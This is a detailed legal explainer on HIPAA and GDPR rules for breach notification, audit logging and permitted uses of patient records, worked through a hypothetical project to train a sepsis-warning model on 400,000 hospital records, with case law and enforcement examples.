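For example, a thief might steal an encrypted drive that holds the only copy of last week's heart recordings. The thief cannot read the recordings, but the patients' doctors have lost access to them. If the doctors can repeat them with little harm, the loss creates some risk but not a high one, so the hospital must notify the authority but does not have to write to the patients. Without encryption, it would probably have to do both, because a stranger could read the recordings. Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach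 notification, the loss of encrypted data that have no backup may likewise require notification.

If the missing recordings put patients in serious danger, the hospital should not rely on Article 34(3)(a), because encryption keeps strangers from reading the data but does not replace a lost copy. If the authority considers the risk high, it can also order the hospital to tell patients.

HIPAA's definition of a breach covers acquisition, access, use and disclosure, but not destruction or unavailability. If a flood destroys a hospital's server, HIPAA doesn't require breach notices, although its Security Rule separately requires backups. Under the GDPR, the hospital may have to report the same loss to the supervisory authority within 72 hours if it had failed to protect or back up the data.

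### Three breaches in the sepsis project

The probable results under the current rules are as follows.

| Incident | HIPAA | GDPR: authority | GDPR: patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen encrypted laptop, key safe | No notice | No notice if the data exist elsewhere | No notice |
| Cloud bucket copied together with its key | Notice to patients, HHS and media | Notice within 72 hours | Notice |
| Ransomware on an unlocked database | Notice, unless the group shows a low probability of compromise | Notice in nearly every case | Notice if the attacker probably took data or care suffers seriously |

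A thief steals an engineer's laptop from her car. Her notebooks on it contain rows about 3,000 patients, but the laptop was switched off and its whole disk was encrypted. Under HIPAA, the PHI was secured, so her group does not need to apply the four-factor test, though it still has to document the security incident. Under the GDPR, the group records the breach, and it can treat a risk to patients as unlikely because the disk was encrypted and the original records remain in the staging area.

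These results would change if the engineer had taped her password to the laptop or been logged in when it was stolen. The group therefore needs to find out quickly what state the laptop was in. A device-management system's record of the laptop's encryption settings would be better evidence than the engineer's memory.

If an attacker steals the login of an engineer whose account can both read the project's bucket (a container for files in cloud storage) and use its key, the cloud service decrypts each file as the attacker downloads it. HHS treats encrypted data as secured only if nobody has breached the "confidential process or key" that could decrypt it. The attacker controls that process, so the data does not qualify, even though the key never leaves the key service.

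The American group cannot rely on the four-factor test either, because the bucket holds detailed charts, the recipient is a criminal, and the logs record successful downloads. Blocking the account prevents further copying but does not recover the files. The group must notify all 400,000 patients within 60 days, along with HHS and the media in each state where the breach affects more than 500 residents. A European group must notify its authority within 72 hours and tell patients without undue delay. The exception in Article 34(3)(a) does not apply, because the attacker can read the data.

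If the attacker had copied the encrypted files through an account that could not use the key, the legal result would have been similar to that for the stolen laptop. This is a strong practical reason to separate permission to copy files from permission to decrypt them.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data with the attacker's key so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring access. In this case, it enters through an administrator's account while the database is running. The group has encrypted its disks, but the running system has already unlocked them for that account.

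Under HHS's 2016 ransomware guidance, data are unsecured PHI while the system has them decrypted for use, even if the disk is encrypted. HHS also treats an attacker's encryption of the data as acquisition, because the attacker has taken control of them. It therefore presumes a breach unless the four-factor test shows a low probability of compromise. Network logs showing that no data left, together with knowledge of what that type of ransomware does, could support such a finding. HHS adds that a high risk of losing access to the data, or of the data being altered, may indicate compromise.

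HHS's guidance also describes the attacker's acquisition of data as a disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's later view that theft is not disclosure by the victim. A hospital in Texas might cite the court's view to argue that it need not give notice, but it would be taking a considerable risk because the definition of a breach also includes acquisition and access.

Under the GDPR, a ransomware attack is a breach even if the attacker copied nothing, because the organisation has lost access to its data. The duty to notify depends heavily on the consequences, as two cases in the EDPB's 2021 guidelines show. In the first, a small manufacturer's data were already encrypted with a key the attacker did not obtain, and the firm restores them from a backup within hours. The EDPB concludes that it need only document the incident. In the second, a hospital takes two working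 days to restore most of its data and has to postpone operations. It must notify both the supervisory authority and the patients, even though its logs show that no data left.

The sepsis project could resemble either example. If the ransomware hits a separate training database with a good backup, no patient's treatment changes. The group would still probably have to notify the authority, because the records were readable and it may take weeks to rule out copying. If the ransomware reaches the live records doctors rely on, the risk to patients may be high from the start.

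### Proposed changes to the GDPR's rules

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would require controllers to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling patients. It would also extend the deadline to 96 hours after the controller becomes aware of the breach, according to the wording quoted in Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal also provides for a common notification template and a list of situations in which a high risk is likely, according to *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* by the law firm McDermott.

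The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to other parts of the Omnibus but supported the changes to breach notification. The proposal would spare authorities many reports of minor incidents and leave more to the controller's judgement. At present, an authority that receives a report can conclude that the controller has underestimated the danger and order it to tell patients. Under the proposal, a controller that underestimated the danger would not have to send the report.

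In its early drafts, the Council, which represents the member states, accepted the high-risk threshold but kept the 72-hour deadline so that authorities would hear sooner about breaches of highly sensitive data. It later moved to 96 hours because several governments wanted more simplification, according to a June 2026 note from its presidency, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026).

The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the mandate would give controllers 96 hours to report a breach and change which breaches they must report. It probably keeps the high-risk threshold, which was in both the Commission's proposal and the June draft. The Commission wanted a single EU-wide entry point for reports, while the Council wants one in each member state, according to White's *EU member states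 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Neither text is law. Parliament must still adopt its position and then negotiate with the Council. Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

With a high-risk threshold and a 96-hour deadline, the group would still not have to notify anyone about the stolen laptop. It would have one more day to report the copied bucket to the authority, but would still have to tell patients without undue delay. The largest change would be for ransomware on a well-backed-up training database, where the group might no longer have to notify the authority if it could show that the attacker had probably copied nothing.

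## Logging and reviewing who has seen patient records

An audit log records who did what to which data, and when. After a suspected breach, a hospital needs one to show whether anyone opened the files, and a patient who thinks a colleague has read her chart needs one to prove it. HIPAA requires organisations to keep logs and review them. The GDPR has no article on logging, but its security and accountability rules lead to similar duties, and the Dutch data protection authority has fined hospitals that kept logs but rarely reviewed them. Vendors designed most hospital logging for staff who open one chart at a time, so a project that reads 400,000 charts at once needs to keep additional records of its own.

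### HIPAA's logging duties

The duties come from several provisions of the Security Rule, all in the eCFR's *Security and Privacy*. An organisation must:

1. Give every user a unique name or number, so that it can track who did what (§ 164.312(a)(2)(i)).
2. Verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be (§ 164.312(d)).
3. Record and examine activity in systems that contain or use ePHI (§ 164.312(b), the "audit controls" standard).
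4. Regularly review records of that activity, such as audit logs and access reports (§ 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)).
5. Respond to suspected security incidents, document their outcomes and sanction staff who break the rules (§ 164.308(a)(6) and (a)(1)(ii)(C)).

None of these is addressable, so an organisation cannot decline one by documenting its reasons. Each also depends on the ones before it. If six engineers share a login called "research", a reviewer cannot tell from the log which of them opened a chart.

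The rule does not list the events a log must capture or the fields an entry must contain, and it does not define "regularly", so the organisation has to decide these itself, based on its risk analysis. Audit controls apply to any system that contains or uses ePHI. In the sepsis project, this includes the staging area, the annotation tool and the training cluster as well as the hospital's record system. Business associates have the same duties, so the company must log and review activity on its own machines.

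HHS's January 2025 proposal, which is not in force, would go further by requiring organisations to monitor activity in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorised access.

### Whether HIPAA's six-year rule covers raw logs

HIPAA does not clearly require organisations to keep audit logs for six years, though they often hear that it does. Section 164.316(b) requires an organisation to keep its security policies and procedures for six years, along with a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires it to document. The period runs from the day the document was created or the day it was last in effect, whichever is later.

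HIPAA's six-year retention rule can be read to cover every log entry, because a log is a written record of activity. It can also be read to cover only what another provision expressly requires the organisation to document, such as the outcome of a security incident. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the audit-controls standard requires organisations to "record and examine" activity and does not use the word "document". Under that reading, the hospital group would have to keep its review procedures and incident reports for six years, and would use its risk analysis to decide how long to keep the raw log entries.

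Organisations have practical reasons to keep at least some raw entries for the full period. HHS can bring a penalty case up to six years after a violation, and an organisation without logs may have little evidence to defend itself with. Patients can also ask about disclosures made during the previous six years.

### What American patients can find out

Under § 164.528, a patient has a right to an "accounting of disclosures", a list of the times a covered entity gave her PHI to someone outside it. For each disclosure, the list must give the date, the recipient's name (and address, if known), the purpose and a brief description of the information. The covered entity has 60 days to answer and may take another 30 if it explains the delay. The first list in any 12-month period is free.

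This right covers disclosures but not uses within the organisation, so patients cannot use it to find out whether a nurse or data scientist employed by the hospital opened their chart. It also excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, disclosures the patient authorised, and disclosures of a limited data set, a version of the records without names and most other direct identifiers. Congress voted in 2009 to extend the right to cover disclosures for treatment, payment and operations when a provider uses electronic records. HHS proposed rules for this in 2011 but never finalised them, and the regulation still excluded these disclosures in July 2026.

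Research disclosures made without the patient's authorisation generally do count. For a project involving 50 or more people, the hospital may give a simplified account. Instead of tracing each patient's data, it lists the research projects for which it may have disclosed her PHI, and for each one gives:

- the name of the project, with a plain description of its purpose and of how the hospital selected records;
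- the type of PHI disclosed;
- the dates or period of the disclosures;
- the name, address and telephone number of the sponsor and of the researcher who received the data;
- a statement that her PHI may or may not have been included.

When a project is reasonably likely to have received a patient's data, the hospital must help her contact the sponsor and the researcher if she asks.

If the company in the sepsis project works as a business associate on the group's own health care operations, the project will not appear in an accounting of disclosures for any of the 400,000 patients. If the company instead receives identifiable records for research without the patients' authorisation, all of them are entitled to the simplified entry.

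A federal advisory committee told HHS in 2004 that even the simplified method had not relieved the administrative burden, because a large medical centre may have a very long list of projects to send. It predicted that some institutions would ignore the requirement because risking a penalty would cost them less than complying. A patient also learns very little from a list of several hundred studies that "may or may not" have used her records.

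### Deriving a logging duty from the GDPR

The GDPR's general principles lead to a similar result. Under Article 4, consulting a record counts as processing, and Article 5(1)(f) requires protection against unauthorised processing. A hospital therefore has to guard against its own staff reading charts without a reason, as well as against outsiders. Article 25 requires it to restrict access by default, but doctors have to open unfamiliar patients' charts in emergencies, so the hospital cannot block every improper look-up in advance. It has to detect some of them afterwards, which requires a log.

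Access logs help detect misuse only if someone reviews them, so the security duty in Article 32 of the GDPR extends to reviewing them when health data is processed on a large scale. Logs also help the controller demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2). Without them, it could hardly show that its staff opened files only on its instructions, as Article 29 requires.

National law often supplies the detailed logging requirements. A Dutch decree, for example, requires care providers to follow the national standards NEN 7510, on information security in health care, and NEN 7513, on logging. NEN 7513 requires five fields for every event in a patient's record: what happened, the date and time, the patient, the user, and the responsible person on whose behalf the user acted. The last field is particularly useful when software reads records on an engineer's behalf.

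### A nurse's case against Finland

In *I v. Finland* (2008), ten years before the GDPR applied, the European Court of Human Rights found fault with a public hospital's logging. The applicant was a nurse with HIV who worked in the hospital's eye clinic and received treatment in another of its clinics. In 1992 she began to suspect that colleagues knew her diagnosis. At the time, all hospital staff could open the patient register.

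She asked the county authorities to find out who had read her file. The hospital could not tell them because its system kept only the five most recent look-ups, usually listed the department instead of the person, and deleted even that when the file went back to the archive. The nurse sued and lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had read her file unlawfully, and ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

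The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Finland had violated a patient's right to respect for private life. It said the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record keeping when they made her prove her case. If the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened her file, she would have been in a better position. The court awarded her €5,771.80 for the legal costs she had been made to pay, €8,000 for distress and €20,000 for her own costs.

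The judgment applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states, and the court relied heavily on a Finnish data protection statute that the hospital had breached. It therefore does not set a detailed logging standard for every European hospital. Its reasoning about evidence is still persuasive under the GDPR, which also requires the controller to prove that its security was adequate.

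### Fines for logs that nobody read

The Haga hospital in The Hague had a much better system than the Finnish one. It logged every action in its electronic patient records. In April 2018 it reported a breach to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, after staff had looked up a well-known Dutch patient. An internal inquiry found that 197 employees had opened the file, 100 of them unlawfully. The hospital later corrected the second figure to 85.

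The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Haga €460,000. In its decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), it faulted the hospital for letting staff log in with only a user name and password and for not reviewing its logs regularly. From January to October 2018, the hospital checked one file on its own initiative, the famous patient's, and six at the request of patients or employees. It planned to check six randomly chosen files each year, starting in 2019.

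Haga argued that checking was laborious because someone had to generate the log for a file and then work out, line by line, whether each user belonged to the patient's treatment team. The first three of five steps took about eight hours on average, which the hospital estimated was a third to a half of the whole job. A complete check therefore took 16 to 24 hours, and six checks a year would take at most 144 hours.

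The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that reviewing six files was far too few for a hospital with about 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits a year. It considers random samples and responses to complaints insufficient, and says reviews must be systematic and consistent. It approved Haga's plan to check, every week, all files opened through the emergency procedure, which lets staff override access limits after giving a reason. However, the hospital also had to look for misuse by staff with ordinary access rights. If it lacked suitable software, it had to do this by hand.

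The authority did not say how many files would be enough. Haga estimated that checking 500 files a year would take 8,000 to 12,000 hours, the work of about five to seven full-time employees, so in practice a large hospital needs software to do much of the sorting.

Haga also faced a penalty of €100,000 for every two weeks after the deadline in October 2019, up to €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital*. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague reduced the original fine to €350,000. *GDPR decisions* (2021), by the law firm Holst, Advokater, explains that the fine consisted of a basic amount of €310,000 and two additions of €75,000 each. The court accepted the basic amount but reduced the additions because the hospital had taken steps against unauthorised access and had improved its logins and log reviews while contesting the fine.

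The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined a second Dutch hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, €440,000 for the same two failures (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2020). During the investigation, OLVG introduced a fixed procedure for reviewing logs, and it did not appeal the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*.

Patients can also sue. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) comments on a judgment that held the Dutch hospital Bravis liable for the harm an employee caused by unlawfully viewing a patient's file.

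Courts sometimes reduce the fines that authorities set. The Belgian data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit) fined a hospital €200,000 over its security after a cyberattack, according to the law firm Stibbe's *Belgian data protection authority fines hospital after data breach*. An appeal court reduced the fine to €50,000 on 3 September 2025. The authority has taken the case to Belgium's highest court, according to a note it added to its decision, *Beslissing ten gronde nr. 166/2024* (2024).

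### American settlements over unreviewed access

Memorial Healthcare System, which has six hospitals in South Florida, paid HHS $5.5 million to settle potential HIPAA violations and agreed to a corrective action plan, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). A former employee of an affiliated doctor's practice was able to access patient records repeatedly for a year undetected, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That access affected 80,000 people. Including people affected by employees' improper access, the total was 115,143, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

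Memorial had policies on access, but nobody checked whether people followed them. Routinely comparing active logins with current staff lists might have exposed the account within weeks. The same comparison would be easy to run in the sepsis project, where engineers' cloud accounts remain after they leave the company.

Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid $240,000 in 2023 after OCR found that 23 emergency department security guards had used their logins to read the records of 419 people without a work-related reason. The guards were current employees with valid accounts, so checking access logs against a list of former employees would not have exposed them. A reviewer would have had to notice that security guards were reading medical notes.

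In 2025 OCR cited poor log review in at least two cases. BayCare, a Florida health system, paid $800,000 after a patient complained that a stranger had photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through her chart. As in the Memorial case, OCR traced the access to a former employee's login, here from a doctor's practice that could use BayCare's record system. OCR also imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Warby Parker on three grounds, one of which was that the company had failed to review system activity. Attackers had logged in to customer accounts with passwords stolen from other websites.

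### What European patients can learn from logs

The leading judgment on patients' access to logs, *Case C-579/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a request made to a bank. J.M., who had been both an employee and a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had done so, when and why. The bank refused to name the employees but explained that its internal auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, because a person with his surname owed money to a customer he advised.

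The CJEU held that he had a right to know the dates and purposes of the look-ups. Each look-up was an act of processing, and he needed its date to check whether it was lawful at the time. The log would also show how often staff had looked, helping him judge whether the bank's explanation was true. The court added that a controller may have to provide a copy of the information in its log if that is necessary to answer the request.

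J.M. had no general right to the employees' names. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to know the recipients of their data, but staff who act under the controller's authority and on its instructions are not recipients. According to the legal news service Mondaq, however, the controller must disclose names if the person cannot effectively exercise his rights without them, and it must take the employees' own rights into account. Disclosure may be justified, for example, if an employee acted outside the controller's instructions, as a nurse does when snooping in patient records.

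The court said the bank's regulated business made no difference, so the same reasoning applies to hospitals. A European patient can generally learn when hospital staff opened her chart and for what purpose, whereas HIPAA gives an American patient no such right. She can also learn the name of the company that trains the sepsis model, because the definition of a recipient includes outside organisations working for the controller. Article 89 allows national law to restrict the right of access when data are used for research.

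The judgment concerned people looking up individual records. It does not settle how much detail a hospital must give a patient whose record a program read along with several hundred thousand others. At a minimum, she should be able to learn that the hospital used her data to train a model, and when.

### Why hospital logs miss much of a training project

When a doctor opens a chart, the record system logs the doctor's name, the patient's name and the time. Three features of a model-training project disrupt this logging.

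A machine-learning project's first data extraction may bypass patient charts. An analyst sends one query to the database behind the record system and receives data on 400,000 patients. Depending on its settings, the system may record no chart openings, one line with the text of the query, or 400,000 separate entries. The single line identifies the patients only if someone can reconstruct the query's result, which changes as the hospital updates its records. If the system writes 400,000 entries, a reviewer looking for staff who snooped on patients has to search through them, and each repeat of the query adds another 400,000.

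Training jobs also usually run under service accounts, which are logins for programs. HIPAA allows an organisation to grant access rights to software, and a service account may have a unique name, such as "svc-train". But if eight engineers can start jobs through that account, the log does not show which of them did. An engineer could even log in as the service account and browse the tables by hand, and her activity would look like the program's.

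The hospital's log also doesn't track what happens to the data after the analyst exports them. It shows that she created a file on Tuesday, but not that a colleague copied it on Wednesday or that an annotator read 200 of the notes in it. Each system that receives a copy needs its own log, and someone has to be able to connect the entries. HIPAA has an addressable specification for recording the movements of hardware and electronic media and who is responsible for them. This helps with a drive sent by courier but is awkward to apply to a file that a script copies between two cloud accounts. One remedy is to keep the data in a single controlled environment that logs all access and prevents downloads, as European law will require for some research.

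### A sample log entry for a training job

A workable approach is to write one log entry per job instead of one per record the job reads. The entry refers to a fixed version of the dataset, and the hospital group keeps a separate list of the patients in that version. The invented entry below covers one run on the 320,000 patients left after the team sets aside a fifth for evaluation.

| Field | Example | Duty it serves |
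|---|---|---|
| Event | Read dataset; train model | HIPAA audit controls; GDPR Article 32 |
| Start and end | 12 November 2026, 02:14 to 06:50 UTC | Patient's right to dates under GDPR Article 15; dating a breach |
| Program account | svc-sepsis-train-03 | HIPAA unique user identification |
| Responsible person | Engineer E-2291 | HIPAA unique user identification and sanctions; GDPR Article 29; the NEN 7513 field for the person behind the user |
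| Organisation | Name of the company | HIPAA accounting, where it applies; recipients under GDPR Article 15 |
| Purpose and approval | Sepsis warning model, approval 2026-118 | GDPR purpose limitation and Article 15; the purpose in a HIPAA accounting |
| Dataset version | SEP-07, with a separate list of 320,000 coded patient numbers | Answering patients; identifying whom to notify after a breach |
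| Types of data | Vital signs, laboratory values, antibiotic orders | GDPR data minimisation; HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule and breach risk assessment |
| Machine and code version | Node 14, code version 8c1f | Investigating incidents under both laws |
| Output and destination | Checkpoint 0412, project model store | Tracing copies for deletion under GDPR Article 28 |
| Result | Completed; no refused requests | HIPAA incident response, which also covers failed attempts |
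| Integrity check | Fingerprint of this entry and the previous one | Showing that nobody has altered the log; GDPR Article 5(1)(f) and 5(2) |

The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, can fill in most of these fields. It should take the engineer's identity from her login when she submits the job, because she could type any name into a form. It should also refuse jobs that lack an approval number, so nobody has to guess their purpose later.

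The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text of the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The person could hide the change by recalculating all the later codes, so the group should send a copy of the log to a system that the project's engineers cannot change.

The access log entry contains no patient names or test results. The program's technical log should not contain them either, but engineers might print rows of data there, as they do in notebooks.

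The access log still needs an entry for each chart a person opens during labelling or error analysis, because a patient would have the same reasons to object to unnecessary viewing there as on a hospital ward.

### Finding improper access

Hospitals use three main methods to search logs for misuse. The simplest uses rules to flag known warning signs: an employee opens the chart of someone with the same surname or address, a login remains active after its owner has left, or many people open one patient's file in a day. Rules are easy to explain to the employee concerned, but they detect only the kinds of misuse that the people who wrote them anticipated.

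The second method is to look for a link between the employee and the patient, such as an appointment, a prescription or a shift on the patient's ward. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) introduces software that finds such links automatically in a hospital's other data. On a log from the University of Michigan's health system, the software found an explanation for more than 94% of accesses, leaving reviewers far fewer to examine. A link does not prove that an access was proper, since a nurse may have a personal reason to read the chart of a neighbour who is on her ward.

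Anomaly detection compares each access with what is usual, for instance among people in the same job. Boxwala and colleagues (2011), in *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records*, trained two statistical models on 1,291 accesses that privacy officers had labelled as suspicious or appropriate. In a later test, the models flagged 76% and 79% of 58 accesses that separate investigations had confirmed as improper, while a simpler baseline method flagged none. The hospital had already discovered the misuse in the test set, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models find snooping that nobody has suspected.

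A detector's alerts can be mostly wrong even when its error rates are low, because improper access is rare. Suppose that a hospital logs a million accesses, of which 100 are improper. A detector catches 99% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True alerts: 99% of 100 = 99
- False alerts: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

About one alert in a hundred involves improper access. At ten minutes per alert, the hospital would need almost 1,700 hours to find 99 improper accesses, close to a year's work for one person. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when nearly every alert is harmless.

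Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last improper access. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of proper accesses, it would produce about 100 false alerts, and half of all alerts would be real. A hospital can also search for links before running the detector. If that search removes 94% of the proper accesses and none of the improper ones, about 60,000 proper accesses remain. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of those produces 600 false alerts, and about one alert in seven is real. This estimate is optimistic because the remaining accesses are the unusual ones, which a detector is more likely to flag.

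A simple email can be an effective response to unauthorised access. Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large American medical centre whom monitoring software had detected opening records without authorisation. Four of the 219 employees who received an email warning did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received none. Prompt warnings may therefore prevent more snooping than a slow investigation of every case, though a hospital still has to assess whether each improper access is a reportable breach.

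Monitoring a training cluster is easier in one respect, because approved jobs are predictable. The team can list which accounts may read which dataset, and from which machines, and send an alert for anything else. A service account that opens an interactive session at two in the morning, or a job that writes 50 gigabytes outside the project's storage, warrants a call to the engineer. These rules will raise few false alarms if the team keeps the list up to date. They will not detect an engineer who misuses data she has permission to read, for example by opening a relative's chart during error analysis.

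### Keeping and erasing the logs

Access logs are themselves sensitive. An entry showing that a psychiatrist opened a woman's chart suggests that she is a psychiatric patient. The log also shows when employees work, how quickly they work and what they look at. In Pankki S, the CJEU accepted that log data could be personal data of the staff as well as of the customer. A hospital therefore needs to restrict access to its logs and record who reads them. It should also tell employees that it monitors access and why, and avoid using the same data to rank annotators by speed.

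Under the GDPR's storage-limitation principle, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no retention period for logs, and member states and authorities differ on how long to keep them. The French authority, the CNIL, has recommended keeping ordinary access logs for six months to a year, or longer if the controller can justify it.

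Keeping access logs for such short periods would be risky for patient records. The former employee's access at Memorial lasted a year before anyone noticed, so a hospital that deleted logs after six months would have lost half the evidence. J.M. asked his bank about look-ups more than four years old. The Finnish nurse lost her case in the Finnish courts because the hospital had kept almost no record of who had accessed her file. These cases support keeping access logs for health data for several years, but they don't justify keeping them forever.

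The sepsis group could keep full log entries easily searchable for a year or two, then move them to an archive that only its privacy and security staff can open, and delete them after six years unless an investigation or lawsuit is under way. Six years would satisfy the cautious reading of HIPAA. A European controller would have to justify the retention period based on its own risks and national law, because an American retention rule does not by itself make storage necessary under the GDPR.

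Patients may also ask the group to erase their data. If the group removes a woman's record from the dataset, it may still need the entry showing that version SEP-07 included her, because someone may later discover a breach of that version. Article 17 of the GDPR allows a controller to refuse erasure where it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. The group can limit the intrusion by making sure that the patient list holds only her coded number and that the table linking codes to names stays in the hospital. When the group deletes the log, it must also delete the patient list, including any copies in backups.

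## When HIPAA allows patient records to be used for training

None of the permissions in HIPAA's Privacy Rule mentions machine learning, so a training project has to fit one that HHS wrote for other work, such as quality improvement or medical research. Many projects avoid the problem by removing identifiers until the records no longer count as PHI. The main routes for projects that need PHI are as follows.

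| Route | Section of the rule | What the hospital group needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment or health care operations | § 164.506 | A purpose that fits the definition, and a contract if a vendor does the work |
| Patient authorisation | § 164.508 | A signed form from each patient |
| Waiver of authorisation | § 164.512(i) | Documented approval from a review board |
| Review preparatory to research | § 164.512(i) | Three assurances from the researcher |
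| Limited data set | § 164.514(e) | Removal of direct identifiers, and a data use agreement |

HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force, and separate federal rules protect addiction treatment records. A project that satisfies HIPAA may still need a patient's consent under another law.

### Treatment and health care operations

A hospital may use PHI to treat patients without their written authorization. The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* defines treatment as providing, coordinating or managing health care. This covers running the finished sepsis model on current patients. Training the model on the records of 400,000 earlier patients is much harder to classify as treatment, because nobody is caring for those patients when the software processes their records.

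Health care operations are a better fit. The definition covers activities that keep a hospital or health plan running, including quality assessment and improvement, patient safety work, the development of treatment protocols, fraud detection and business planning. On this basis, a hospital could train a model that predicts how many beds it will need in January, or one that warns its own nurses about sepsis. It does not need the patients' signed authorization or a review board's approval.

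The activities must be those "of the covered entity", so this route is narrower for hospitals that want to pool their data. A hospital may disclose PHI for another hospital's quality improvement only if both have, or once had, a relationship with the patient and the PHI concerns that relationship. Two hospital systems in different states will have few patients in common, so they would generally need a shared business associate or one of the research routes.

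### Where operations end and research begins

HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Quality improvement counts as operations only if obtaining such knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. The regulation does not define "generalizable knowledge". According to the official commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS's original proposal described it as knowledge about health that could be applied to people outside the population the covered entity serves. HHS left that explanation out of the final rule, but it is still a useful guide.

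The sepsis project could fall on either side, even with the same records and nearly the same code:

- **Operations:** The hospital group wants its own nurses to treat sepsis sooner. The company trains a model on the group's patients, sets the alert threshold to suit the group's staffing and measures whether antibiotics arrive earlier on its wards. The group uses the results to decide whether to keep the system.
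- **Research:** The group and the company want to learn which early signs predict sepsis in hospital patients generally. They write a study protocol, compare several kinds of model, test the best one at hospitals elsewhere and plan to publish the method so that others can use it.

Publishing a project's results does not by itself make the project research under HIPAA. A hospital may describe a successful improvement project in a journal without having designed it as a study. HHS also accepts, in its commentary on the original rule, that a project's purpose can change. If a hospital later wants to generalise the results of an internal evaluation, HHS advises it to document the change so that it can show the earlier work was lawful. From then on, the work must meet HIPAA's requirements for research.

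If the company wants to sell the sepsis model to hospitals across the country, training it is not part of the group's own operations. The training may count as research, since HIPAA's definition does not exclude commercial studies, but it would have to be a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Building a product that works in any hospital does not necessarily meet that definition. If the work is neither operations nor research, the company will usually need the patients' authorisation or de-identified data.

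Since the distinction depends on purpose, the group should write down its purpose before the analyst extracts any records. An investigator would compare that document with the contract, the grant application and the company's marketing. If the document describes local quality improvement but the contract gives the company worldwide rights to the model, the group will struggle to defend its choice.

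### Authorisation and the review board's waiver

A patient's authorisation is the most flexible route because it can cover almost any purpose described in the form. The form must identify the information, the purpose, who may disclose the PHI and who may receive it. It must also give an expiry date or event, though a research form may state that there is none. It must explain that the patient can revoke the authorisation in writing, whether treatment depends on signing, and that HIPAA may no longer protect the information once the recipient has it. Since 2013, HHS has accepted that a form can cover future studies if it describes them well enough for the patient to expect them.

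Revoking an authorization does not affect what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. The group would have to leave the patient out of later datasets, but it probably would not have to retrain a model it had already finished.

Authorisation works well for a study of 300 volunteers but badly for one of 400,000 past patients. One mailing at $2 a letter would cost $800,000. If 30% signed, the team would have 120,000 records, which would not be a random sample. Patients who died of sepsis could not sign, although a personal representative might sign for them, and their records are among the most important for training the model.

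A review board can therefore waive the requirement for research. This may be an institutional review board, which oversees research on people, or a privacy board set up for this purpose. A privacy board must include at least one member with no ties to the hospital or the study's sponsor, and nobody may review a project in which they have a conflict of interest. Bricker Graydon reproduces § 164.512(i), under which the hospital must obtain documentation of the board's decision. The board must find that the project meets three criteria:

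1. The use or disclosure poses no more than a minimal risk to patients' privacy. The researchers need an adequate plan to protect identifiers, another to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and written assurances that they will not reuse the PHI or pass it on, with narrow exceptions.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
3. They could not practicably do it without access to the PHI.

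The sepsis study could meet the second criterion because it is large and a low response rate would bias its results. The third criterion is harder to meet. A board should ask why a limited data set would not be enough. The team might answer that it needs record numbers to follow patients between hospitals, or that the nurses' notes contain names that software cannot reliably remove. If the team needs the names only to join tables, it can destroy them soon afterwards and train on the remaining data.

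The assurance against reuse matters most to the company because it bars the company from keeping the identifiable records for its next product, though the rule allows reuse in other research that HIPAA would permit. The board's approval does not require the hospital to share any records. Separate federal rules on human research may also apply, but they exempt much secondary research that HIPAA already regulates.

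### Looking before the study begins

Researchers often need to know whether a hospital has enough suitable patients before they can write a protocol. HHS's *Privacy Rule* guidance on research covers these reviews preparatory to research, as well as authorisation and waivers. The researcher must assure the hospital that she wants the PHI only to prepare the research, that it is necessary for that purpose, and that she will not remove any of it from the hospital.

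An engineer could use this route to count how many of the group's patients had a lactate test within an hour of admission, but she could not copy their results to the company's cloud and begin training. In 2016 Congress directed HHS to clarify that researchers may do such a review remotely if adequate safeguards are in place and the researchers do not copy or keep the PHI.

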